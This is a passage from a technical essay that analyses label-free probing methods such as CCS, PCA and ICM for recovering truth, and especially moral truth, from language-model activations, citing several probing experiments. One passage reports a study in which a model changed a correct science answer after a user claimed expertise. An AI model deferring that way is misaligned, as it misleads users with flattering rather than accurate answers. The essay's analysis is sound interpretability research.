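The conversion keeps the probe's scores wherever the probe gives the answer that the target feature requires, and replaces both scores with one minus their value wherever it gives the opposite answer. Three things then need checking.

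1. The consistency loss is the square of $p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no}) - 1$. Flipping both scores turns this number into $1 - p(\text{yes}) - p(\text{no})$, which is the same number with the opposite sign, so its square does not change.
2. The corrected confidence loss takes the smallest of four numbers. Flipping the scores makes $p(\text{yes})$ change places with $1 - p(\text{yes})$, and $p(\text{no})$ with $1 - p(\text{no})$. The four numbers are the same as before, so the smallest is too.
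3. The averaged prediction $\tilde p$ becomes $1 - \tilde p$, so it moves to the other side of 0.5 and the answer changes.

Suppose a probe follows majority opinion and scores "Is it wrong to eat meat? Yes" at 0.2 and the "No" text at 0.9. Its corrected loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and its averaged prediction is 0.15, so the answer is no. After the flip, the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, and the loss is still 0.02, but the prediction is 0.85. Flipping this one question turns the majority's probe into the vegan's. Flipping the questions about organs, meat, promises and holidays turns it into the utilitarian's. The original loss would be 0.05 for the majority's scores on meat and 0.02 for the vegan's, but only because it is biased towards low scores.

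The published proof has one gap. It treats $1 - \tilde p > 0.5$ as equivalent to $\tilde p \le 0.5$, but the two differ when the prediction is exactly 0.5. Flipping the scores then leaves the prediction at 0.5, so the answer to that question doesn't flip. Such ties should almost never occur in practice.

### What a linear probe can fit

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems prove only that these probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. In principle, the linear probe could be so limited that it can fit only the truth.

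With few questions it is not nearly limited enough. Suppose there are $N$ questions, and the model computes $d$ activations for each text. After normalisation, question $i$ has a list $a_i$ for its "Yes" text and a list $b_i$ for its "No" text. Pick any column of answers. To fit it, the probe's weights $\theta$ must satisfy

$$\theta \cdot a_i = t_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \cdot b_i = -t_i,$$

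where $t_i$ is positive if the answer to question $i$ is yes and negative if it is no. These are $2N$ linear equations with $d$ unknowns.

Normalisation has subtracted the averages, so the $a_i$ add up to zero, and so do the $b_i$. The targets $t_i$ must therefore add up to zero too, which we can arrange if the column contains at least one yes and one no. The vegan's column has four yeses and two noes, so we can use targets of +1 for yes and −2 for no. The two zero sums also make two of the equations redundant, leaving $2N - 2$. If the lists are in general position apart from this, meaning that no further linear relation holds between them, a solution exists whenever $2N - 2 \le d$. Multiplying $\theta$ by a large number then pushes every score towards 0 or 1, and the loss towards zero.

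So a linear probe on $d$ activations can fit any non-constant column for up to $d/2 + 1$ questions. Ten activations are enough for the six questions. Llama 3.1 70B computes 8,192 activations per word at each layer, so a probe on it could fit any non-constant column for up to 4,097 questions. Burns and colleagues trained on at most 600 questions from each dataset.

A linear probe can't fit the two constant columns, "everything is wrong" and "nothing is wrong", however many activations there are. To answer yes to every question, it would need $\theta \cdot a_i$ to be greater than $\theta \cdot b_i$ every time, but both average zero across the questions. It can fit the other 62 of the 64 columns. "Nothing is wrong" is the position of the error theorist, who thinks that all moral claims fail because there are no moral facts. CCS rules out this position regardless of the evidence, as a side effect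 of a step meant only to remove the words "Yes" and "No".

Linearity becomes a real constraint with more questions. If the activations are scattered at random, a probe can still fit most columns until the number of questions gets close to $d$, and after that almost none. With about 130,000 questions, the number of scenarios in ETHICS, a linear probe over 8,192 activations can produce at most about $2^{44{,}000}$ of the $2^{130{,}000}$ possible columns, so a column made by coin tosses has practically no chance of being one of them. But the constraint helps identify moral truth only if it rules out rivals such as majority opinion and utilitarianism, and there is no reason to expect that it does. A model that has learned to predict what people approve of may well represent approval in a form that a linear probe can read.

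Burns suggested in a companion essay to the CCS work that truth-like features might be few enough to list and sort through. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because language models can represent a great many features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review the theory behind this doubt in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A network can store more features than it has activations by letting their directions overlap, so the width of a layer puts no simple limit on the length of the list. They also rank the kinds of evidence about features and place successful probes near the bottom. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

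### More logic

Negation is a very small part of logic, so the obvious remedy is to require consistency with more of it. Kaarel Hänni, writing on behalf of a team of AI safety researchers, proposed searching for a feature that respects all the rules of inference. For example, if it treats "A" and "if A then B" as true, it must also treat "B" as true. He also proposed requiring full probabilistic coherence, so that the scores could be the probabilities of statements under a single distribution over ways the world might be. He describes the general strategy as writing down the relations that a concept must satisfy and then looking for something in the model that satisfies them.

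Propositional logic doesn't exclude any of the 64 columns of answers to the six questions. For each column, a truth table gives exactly one value to every compound statement built from the six answers with "and", "or", "not" and "if", so every column extends to a logically consistent set of verdicts. Compounds can show that someone has mistaken a probe's false end for its true end, as Burns and colleagues noted, but they can't show that a moral view is itself inverted. Somebody who thinks that kidnapping is permissible and that saving lives is wrong can still use "and" correctly. Probabilistic coherence doesn't exclude any column either, because full confidence in any one column is coherent, and so is any mixture of them.

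Logical consistency rules out more sets of answers when the questions depend on one another, and it can then exclude a serious candidate for the moral truth. Suppose three raters answer three questions, and all accept that if the first two answers are yes, the third must be yes too.

| | Does eating meat cause serious suffering? | Is it wrong to cause serious suffering for pleasure? | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
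|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's verdicts are inconsistent even though each rater's are consistent. A search that enforced this inference would therefore reject majority opinion, at least as a list of separate majority verdicts, which is an advance on CCS. But the list can be repaired in more than one way, and logic doesn't determine which is right. We could keep the majority's two premises and conclude that eating meat is wrong, or keep its conclusion and give up a premise. Ana, Ben and Carla each pass the test, as would any persona with consistent opinions. This is why Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in later methods, whatever consistency properties researchers add.

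#### Like cases

Ethics has its own consistency requirements. The best known is to treat like cases alike, which means giving two acts the same verdict unless they differ in a morally relevant way. Unlike negation, this requirement links the answers to different questions.

The mildest form of consistency, giving the same verdict when cases are reordered or reworded, is uncontroversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, people's judgments about hypothetical cases depend heavily on arbitrary things such as the order in which they see them, and even professional philosophers are prone to this. Nobody thinks that the order makes an act right or wrong. Requiring this consistency would remove many such influences without moral labels. But a utilitarian, a Kantian and a vegan campaigner with steady opinions would all pass this test, so it cannot identify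 which of their views is true.

To exclude any of them, a researcher has to claim that two different acts are morally alike. If the researcher decides that killing the patient and breaking the promise are alike, because both break a rule to produce a better result, the 64 columns drop to 32, but all four columns in the table remain. If the researcher then decides that eating meat and taking the expensive holiday are alike, because both put a pleasure above something far more important to someone else, 16 columns remain, and the vegan's is no longer among them.

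The vegan could reply that the cases differ because people who buy meat pay for harm, while the holidaymaker only fails to prevent harm. The utilitarian thinks this difference doesn't matter. Ethicists have long disagreed about this, and the researcher takes a side by writing a consistency rule that covers both cases.

#### Rankings

A search could also compare pairs of acts and require the comparisons to be transitive, so that if kidnapping is worse than lying and lying is worse than eating meat, kidnapping must be worse than eating meat. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, which extended CCS to rankings, though not for moral questions. They found that prompting a model did not always give self-consistent rankings, and that their label-free probes ranked items at least as well as prompting did.

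Transitivity is a much stronger constraint than negation. Six acts give 15 comparisons and $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible sets of answers, of which only $6! = 720$ are transitive, so transitivity rules out about 98% of them. But any numerical score without ties produces a transitive ranking, including how many people disapprove of an act, how much suffering it causes, or how many letters its description has. Hänni acknowledges the same problem with his own proposal for finding a model's preferences, which is to look for a feature that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity. He notes that ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity would satisfy them.

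A ranking also doesn't determine where wrongness begins. Any of the 64 columns fits some transitive ranking, because we can rank all the acts marked wrong in that column above all the others and draw the line between the two groups.

### Acts and omissions

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, offers a more promising rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), one axiom of the standard system is that nobody has a duty both to do something and not to do it. Since an act is forbidden when there is a duty not to do it, the axiom implies that an act and its omission can't both be forbidden.

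A researcher could apply this rule by asking two questions about each act, such as "Is it wrong to eat meat?" and "Is it wrong not to eat meat?". There are four possible pairs of answers, and the rule excludes the pair in which both are yes. The other three match the traditional categories of forbidden, obligatory and optional acts. For six acts, the rule reduces the number of possible columns from 4,096 to $3^6 = 729$.

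The rule also helps show which way round the answers go, which negation could not do. Suppose someone reads every "wrong" in a set of moral verdicts as "not wrong", and vice versa.

| Original status of the act | Wrong to do it? | Wrong not to do it? | After the reversal | Does the reversal pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | yes | no | obligatory | yes |
| Obligatory | no | yes | forbidden | yes |
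| Optional | no | no | wrong either way | no |

A single optional act is enough to detect the reversal, without any judgment about whether kidnapping is wrong. Of the 729 columns, 665 contain an optional act, so the rule excludes their reversals. The other 64 contain none.

The utilitarian's column is one of these 64. Simple utilitarianism requires the act with the best result and forbids the rest. Of the six acts, it requires lying to the murderer, killing the patient and breaking the promise, and forbids the other three. The exact reverse of this column also passes the rule, even though it requires kidnapping children. Adding a question about which sock to put on first would probably solve the problem, since even a utilitarian should consider that choice optional.

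The rule fixes the direction of the verdicts but does not help to choose between moral views. Any theory that places each act in one of the three classes satisfies it automatically. The same is true of the other axioms of the standard system, as its usual interpretation shows. That interpretation marks at least one possible world as acceptable and counts an act as obligatory if people do it in every acceptable world. All the axioms then hold, whichever worlds are marked. A utilitarian would mark the happiest worlds, and a Kantian those in which everyone does their duty. A sadist could mark the worlds with the most suffering, and his theory would also satisfy the axioms.

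The rule is not neutral either, because it excludes genuine moral dilemmas. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi camp guard tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and says he will kill both if she refuses. Some philosophers think she is required to save each child and will do wrong whatever she chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that this is not a contradiction by itself. The negation of "she must save her son" is "it is not the case that she must save her son", not "she must save her daughter".

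The case conflicts with the rule only if we add another principle, that anything a required act makes unavoidable is also required. The mother is required to save each child, but saving her daughter means not saving her son, so she is required both to save him and not to save him. Philosophers who deny that genuine dilemmas exist reply that her only duty is to save one child or the other. Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would not allow genuine dilemmas, and philosophers began to question this seriously only in the last sixty years or so.

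The rule that no act is both obligatory and forbidden is hard to give up. It follows from the principles that whatever is obligatory is permitted and that an act is permitted exactly when it is not forbidden, which both seem close to definitions. But if genuine moral dilemmas exist, the true moral view breaks the rule, and a search that enforces the rule will reject that view.

### The wording of the pair

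So far, each contrast pair has been a question about whether an act is wrong, answered "Yes" in one half and "No" in the other. A researcher might more naturally write "Eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat is right". But CCS needs exactly one half of each pair to be true, and an act may be both wrong and right, or neither.

"Right" is also ambiguous. It can mean permitted, which is the same as "not wrong", or it can mean required. The next table uses the second meaning and the original loss to score a probe whose outputs match each view.

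| View of the act | Scores for "wrong" and "right" | Loss | Scores for "wrong" and "not wrong" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is forbidden | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| It is optional | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Error theory: no act is right or wrong | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Genuine dilemma: it is both | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Indeterminate: there is no definite answer | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |

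With "wrong" and "right", the philosopher who believes in dilemmas gets the highest loss. (The corrected loss would be 1 for both the dilemma and the error theory.) The high loss doesn't count against this philosopher's view, since it only reflects the researcher's assumption that no act is both right and wrong.

Ordinary opinion also does badly. If most people think that lying to the murderer is required, and that eating meat and taking the holiday are optional, then two of the six pairs have a loss of 1, and the average loss is 0.33. The utilitarian considers each of the six acts either required or forbidden, and so has an average loss of zero. The choice of words therefore favors utilitarianism, which many people reject because it leaves so little optional.

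"Wrong" and "not wrong" is the better pair, but it has its own bias because it hides dilemmas. If an act is both forbidden and required, it is still forbidden, so a faithful probe scores it as wrong and incurs no loss. Only a separate question about omitting the act would reveal the conflict.

If "not wrong" merely denies that the act is wrong, the error theorist has a loss of zero on this pair. But many readers would take "Eating meat is not wrong" to mean that eating meat is morally permissible. The error theorist rejects that too, since permissibility would be another moral fact, so the scores go back to 0 and 0. Even on the first reading, the error theorist answers "not wrong" to all six questions, which produces the constant column that a linear probe can't fit.

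Both wordings penalise indeterminate cases. Some philosophers think that certain questions have no answer, such as exactly when in a pregnancy abortion becomes wrong, if it ever does. If they are right, the correct scores are 0.5 and 0.5, but the probe can lower its loss by favouring one answer. Scores of 0.5 also treat an indeterminate case like an uncertain one. Someone who thinks that neither text is true would want scores of 0 and 0, which give a loss of 1.

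### Theories that predict themselves

Wen and colleagues answer Farquhar and colleagues' criticism of CCS with mutual predictability, which they argue probably enforces subtler kinds of consistency than simple logical rules can express.

The requirement does rule out arbitrary sets of answers. If someone chose the answers by tossing a coin, five of them would not help predict the sixth. But answers that follow a well-known moral theory are about as predictable as answers can be. If a speaker approves of killing the patient and condemns the holiday, a model has probably been trained on enough philosophy to predict that the speaker will also approve of breaking the promise. Wen and colleagues describe a high score as a sign that the labels specify a single coherent concept according to the model. Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics are both coherent concepts, so either could score highly.

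To see how the scores might come out, suppose a language model has learned that 80% of speakers answer the six questions like most people, 10% like the vegan campaigner, 5% like the utilitarian and 5% like the Kantian. The joint probability of a column is then the share of speakers who give those answers. Qiu and colleagues measure coherence by the logarithm of this probability. ICM's score depends instead on how well the other five answers predict each one.

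| Column | Share of speakers | Log of joint probability | ICM's mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 80% | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| Vegan campaigner | 10% | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| Utilitarian | 5% | −3.00 | 0 |
| Strict Kantian | 5% | −3.00 | −2.83 |

Majority opinion has the highest joint probability, but the utilitarian ranks first on ICM's measure, with a perfect score, even though only one speaker in twenty agrees with him. His answers differ from every other column in at least three places, so any five of them identify him and make the sixth certain. The Kantian scores poorly because he differs from most people only about lying to the murderer. When ICM hides that answer, the other five look like an ordinary person's, and the model gives the Kantian's actual answer a probability of 6%.

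These scores depend heavily on which questions are in the set. With a few more about lying, such as whether it is wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings, the model could recognise the Kantian even with one answer missing, and his score would also rise to zero. With enough varied questions, all four columns would have nearly perfect scores, so ICM would have almost no basis for choosing between them and its result might depend on where the search started. Joint probability doesn't have this problem, because the majority's lead over the utilitarian stays the same however many questions there are. But that lead only reflects how many speakers share the majority's opinions.

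Unlike the toy model, a real language model would give some small probability to columns that no speaker holds. The toy model has 60 such columns, and both measures exclude them all. If the moral truth is one of those 60, as it might have been for a model trained only on the writings of people who accepted slavery, neither measure can identify it.

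## Which features do label-free searches find in practice?

Many features fit the CCS loss equally well, and the theorems don't determine which one training will find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a second feature to ordinary datasets, so they knew how a probe would answer if it tracked that feature instead of the correct answers.

They used Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, and two versions of T5, an older model with 11 billion. One of the T5 versions had received instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. They ran CCS, PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, on each model. They repeated each method from 50 random starting points and, unlike Burns and colleagues, reported all the results. They also fitted a probe with labels. It worked well in every experiment, so the correct answers could still be read from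 the activations when the label-free methods missed them.

### Bananas and sheds

In the first experiment, each contrast pair quoted a film review, then called its sentiment "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" in the rest.

On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all three methods at classifying sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100% accuracy, but others that differed only in their random starting points did not.

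The probe's score must depend on the word and the answer together, for example by being high for "positive" followed by "Shed" and for "negative" followed by "Banana". A probe that detected only "Banana" would violate consistency, because both halves of a pair end in the same word and would get the same score. Chinchilla's activations evidently contain this combined property in a form that a linear probe can read, though few people would think to look for it.

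The effect varied between datasets and models. On DBpedia, a collection of short texts grouped by topic, the correct answer remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations, so PCA and k-means still found it. The added words also had less effect on the instruction-tuned T5, though some of its CCS probes still sorted examples by those words.

### Alice's opinions

The next experiment used a feature that is more common in real datasets than the word "banana", a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everybody agrees with and copies. Each review was followed by a randomly chosen view from Alice and then the question "What do you think?". The label-free methods predicted Alice's view accurately but did badly on the sentiment of the review. This time the CCS probes did not split into two groups. The effect was clear in Chinchilla and the ordinary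 T5 after one statement of Alice's view, but the instruction-tuned T5 needed several.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected a repeated word, which is a simpler explanation than that they found Alice's beliefs. If Alice thinks a review is positive, the text that agrees with her is the one in which the word "positive" appears twice. A probe that registered only whether the word was repeated would give the same answers as one that tracked her opinion, so the experiment can't show which of the two the probes detected.

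Another experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. It used DBpedia, where each question offers two possible topics for a text. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice chose a topic. In one version she was always right. In the other she was an anti-capitalist who refused to say "company", so she was wrong whenever a text was about one. Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which end of each probe meant "true", because including the company texts might have led them to reverse a probe that was wrong about companies, making it right about them.

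With the anti-capitalist Alice, almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer about companies but did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on both companies and other topics, although a plot of the activations showed four clusters that a detector could have divided by either the correct answer or Alice's. With the instruction-tuned T5, accuracy stayed high throughout, but with the ordinary T5 the probes mostly detected whether a text was about a company.

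The Chinchilla probes that followed Alice may not have made a mistake. The last line of the prompt reports what Alice says, and according to the examples, she won't say "company" next time either. So if the text is about a company, the line is accurate when it reports that she chose the other topic, and a probe that tracked the truth of that line would match Alice's answer. Adding a speaker to a moral question creates the same ambiguity, because "Alice says that eating meat is wrong" can be true whether or not eating meat is wrong.

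CCS and PCA behaved differently here, but they usually gave similar answers. Two methods that are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently should agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. Farquhar and colleagues calculated this expected agreement for each model and dataset from the accuracies they had measured, and CCS and PCA always agreed more often than expected. They take this as evidence that the consistency condition has little effect and that their results may apply to future methods built on other principles.

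The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and two methods that both fail on the hard ones will agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. PCA on contrast pairs also favours consistent directions, so the two methods are more similar than their descriptions suggest.

### The wording of the prompt

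Farquhar and colleagues also varied the prompt without planting a feature in it. They compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose, using TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The second began by saying that a Professor Smith had been instructed to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The third gave the same instructions without mentioning the professor.

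On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave the worst accuracy, especially with PCA and k-means. The instructions improved accuracy whether or not the prompt mentioned the professor. On the two T5 models, the differences between prompts were less systematic, and the ordinary T5 mostly performed no better than guessing.

The instructions looked like an improvement here because TruthfulQA has an answer key. If the same test used moral questions, an instruction to avoid the prejudices of the age would probably produce different answers from an instruction to respect the traditions of one's community. Without moral labels, nobody could measure which prompt gave more accurate answers.

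### Newer methods and more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 with a wider range of methods. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried plain prompting, prompting with randomly labelled examples, and bootstrapping. They did not run ICM, but bootstrapping is a substitute for it that needs much less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which fits a probe to labels on an easy task and then applies it to a harder one. Their easy task was to judge statements about which of two numbers is larger. All the tests used Llama 3.1 models with no training after pretraining.

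Researchers began with mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which was more correct. Then they added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. Rewriting one solution in the past or future tense changed the accuracy of most methods by no more than 2 points.

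We would expect this ordering if the methods return whatever stands out. A professor's answer is prominent and, in ordinary text, usually good evidence, while the tense of a solution is neither. The same pattern might be harder to notice in ethics, where the opinions of priests, judges and philosophers appear throughout models' training text.

For a less artificial test, Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. Every method gave answers closer to the political labels when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, but almost every method also did so when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions.

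Something similar happened with comments from news sites. Researchers had rated each comment for toxicity and for sexual explicitness, and Canavan and colleagues asked about one or the other. Even when they asked about explicitness, the answers of every existing method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity ratings about as well as the explicitness ratings, or better. Without labels, the prompt is the only way to specify which feature to find, and it often wasn't enough. These tests used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, so they don't show whether the prompt would have more influence on a larger model.

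### Unbalanced questions

CCS needs questions for which "yes" and "no" are correct about equally often. Asking whether each action in a list of ordinary human actions is wrong would almost certainly not meet this requirement, because most ordinary actions aren't wrong.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the mathematics data from 0% to 100%. When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data. The researchers had expected this, because the normalisation should remove truth along with the final word when every claim is true. The same argument applies when every solution is incorrect, but CCS and PCA then did as well as on balanced data, or better. The researchers found this surprising and did not explain it.

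Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues got worse results on a more practical problem, spotting malicious sequences of computer commands. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard generalisation did well. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct or safe item scores higher than an incorrect or malicious one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the 70-billion-weight model, the easy-to-hard probe reached 0.87 and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67. According to their post summarising the work, performance was already low on balanced data because of other salient features, such as the length of the answer.

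### Confidence about political claims

The test closest to ethics mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about how things should be, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. The researchers took these claims from a dataset of typically liberal and conservative statements and had a language model rewrite them so that none could be objectively right or wrong. They thought a good method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in between to the political claims.

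They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. Let $G$ be the scores for mathematics and $P$ the scores for political claims, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. Then

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets of scores. If every political claim scores exactly the mathematics average, the result is 100%. If the two sets have the same distribution, the result is 50%.

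Some methods ranked the mathematics well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the political and mathematical scores had the same average, a relative confidence of 60% would mean that the political scores were spread about 82% as widely as the mathematical ones. The method would then give nearly as extreme scores on gun rights as on arithmetic.

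A figure can also be low because the averages differ, which increases the last term of the formula. A method that gave every political claim the same score would still get only 60% if that score lay about 1.15 standard deviations from the mathematics average. This is part of the reason for the low figure for CCS, which partly separated the examples into mathematics and politics. The researchers admit that mixing two such different kinds of text was unrealistic and made them easy to separate.

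Bootstrapping failed in a more revealing way. It had a good AUROC on the mathematics but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. Someone who saw only these labels could easily mistake them for a discovery about politics, because they were confident and consistent and came from a method that had worked on arithmetic. A liberal might reply that the answers are correct, and the test can't refute that, because the researchers assumed from the start that such claims deserve intermediate scores. But the liberal would need evidence other than the method's success at mathematics.

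A linear probe could produce intermediate scores. Canavan and colleagues trained one with labels, giving the political claims a target of 0.5, and it did well on both the mathematics and the political claims. Nothing in the label-free methods led them to treat the two kinds of question differently.

### Two partial remedies

If the most salient feature is the wrong one, perhaps a less salient one is right. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined the scores of up to 256 probes, either random directions or the leading PCA directions. In one version, each probe in turn labels the training data and is added to the combination, with its scores reversed if it agrees with the current combination on half or fewer of the examples. The procedure does not favour truth over any other feature that many directions share, so it would presumably reinforce majority opinion if that was what they shared.

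Another version uses labels on easy questions to weight the probes. Each probe's weight depends on how well it judges which of two numbers is larger, on the assumption that a probe that does this well is more likely to track truth in general. The researchers also trained single probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary labelled loss on the easy ones.

These methods sometimes beat the existing ones, but none was reliable. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, only the PCA combinations gave answers on LIAR that followed it more than political leaning. But they did no better than the other methods at avoiding toxicity in the news comments. On the mixture of mathematics and politics, the PCA combination weighted by easy labels ranked the mathematics poorly.

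Cluster-Norm, an existing method, groups the activations into clusters and normalises each one separately to try to remove the distracting feature before the search starts. When the prompt included the professor's answer, Cluster-Norm did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA. Canavan and colleagues did not try training the model further on the labels that the methods produced, so they can't rule out that this would help.

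They worry more broadly that failures of this kind will go unnoticed. People most need a label-free method when they have no answer key, and without an answer key they can't tell that the method has found the wrong feature.

### Negation and other kinds of truth

The experiments so far tested whether a search would find truth or a distraction. Other research tests whether there is a single feature of truth, usually by fitting probes to labelled statements of one kind and testing them on another.

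Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS and a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled activations. Using a LLaMA model with 30 billion weights, they reported that both methods failed to generalise "in very basic ways". The network, for example, learned from sentences without "not" and then failed on their negations. CCS sometimes found features uncorrelated with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs, since consistency alone can't guarantee that a method has found the truth.

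Later work suggests that the failure on negation depends heavily on the layer probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on statements of this form. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, meaning they almost always scored true negations below false ones.

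A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would behave like this, because it would give high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms. Somebody who tested only an early layer would have found a probe that was perfectly accurate on plain statements but got every negation backwards.

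The results also depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as the classes of animals and the symbols of the elements, and tested them on negations. With Llama 2 at 7 billion weights, the probes failed on all six topics. They passed on four with the 13-billion version and with Llama 3.1 at 8 billion, on five with Llama 3.1 at 70 billion, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of that model. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found to the models they tested, not to the probes. However, a probe passed if its AUROC was above 0.5, the level expected by chance. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For the 8-billion version this was about the twelfth, where Poulis and colleagues found that the model had not yet fully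 separated truth from the presence of "not", so some of the failures may come from the choice of layer.

Truth directions also depend on the task. Poulis and colleagues found that they appeared later in the model for arithmetic than for simple facts. Probes trained on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and worse still on equations with three. A probe trained on single facts transferred badly to statements that required counting, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. The direction also changed when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct before giving the statement. For simple facts, the new direction was nearly at right angles to the old one. Their models had at most 9 billion weights, so larger ones may be more uniform.

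Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) brought ethics into this literature with *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which compared five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. The ethical items were 4,000 short texts from the commonsense part of ETHICS, such as "I told the jury the correct information", labelled by whether people generally regard the behaviour as ethical. They found that in Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind of truth transferred well to the other four.

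A probe trained on statements about triangles and boiling water may predict the ethical labels by detecting what people generally accept, which would be less surprising than if it had found moral truth. The labels record what people generally accept as ethical, and people also generally accept the true statements about triangles, so a feature for "people would accept this" would transfer across all five kinds. Bao and colleagues raise the same possibility for facts, suggesting that their truth probes probably capture a mixture of truth and widely accepted belief because models learn by imitating human text. Ethical questions that most people get wrong would distinguish the two explanations, but we would first need to know which questions those are.

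The transfer also had limits. Ying and colleagues recorded cases in which the model changed its answer to a science question after a user claimed expertise and gave a different answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth were hardly better than guessing at detecting these changes, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the four non-ethical kinds reached 0.74 on this task before the model's assistant training and 0.62 after it. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, so there was a general direction that training on one domain had not found. Pushing the model's activations along this general direction slightly lowered its confidence in correct answers, whereas pushing along domain-specific directions raised it. The feature that best separates truth from falsehood across domains may therefore not be one the model uses to answer.

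### How much salience explains

In most of these experiments, the outcome depended on salience. For PCA, a feature's salience is roughly the variance it produces in the differences between the halves of the contrast pairs. Suppose that truth moves each difference to +1 or −1 along one direction, and that Alice's opinion moves it to +3 or −3 along another. If each value occurs half the time, the variances are 1 and 9, and PCA returns Alice's opinion. Adding more reviews would not change this, but deleting her sentence from the prompts would. The success of CCS's confidence term, which favours high-variance directions, also fits this explanation, as does ICM's failure to find an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun.

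Variance also helps explain where probes transfer. Ying and colleagues compared the directions of two probes, giving more weight to directions in which the test data varied more. This measure of similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well one probe did on the other's task, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure, which weights all directions equally.

Outside PCA, "salience" is defined less precisely. Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that political leaning is more salient than factual correctness, largely because most methods found political leaning. Predicting which feature a method will find would require an independent measure of salience, made before the search. Salience also changes with the model, the layer and the wording of the prompt, so a single list of a model's most salient features would not be enough to make these predictions.

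Experiments with planted features make failures look easier to notice than they are. Alice's opinion was random, so a probe that tracked it got only half of the reviews right and had obviously failed. If Alice had been right about nine reviews in ten, the same probe would have scored 90% and looked like a success. Majority moral opinion may also be right about most questions, since it condemns kidnapping and approves of returning lost wallets, so a probe that tracked it could look successful too.

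In the film-review experiments, a probe trained on labels could still read the sentiment after the search had missed it. This control showed that the correct feature was in the activations and that the search had found a more salient one instead. Nobody can run the same control for moral truth without moral labels they already trust. If a search over moral questions returned majority opinion, it would therefore be unclear whether moral truth was in the activations but less salient, or not there at all.

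## What have label-free methods recovered from moral questions?

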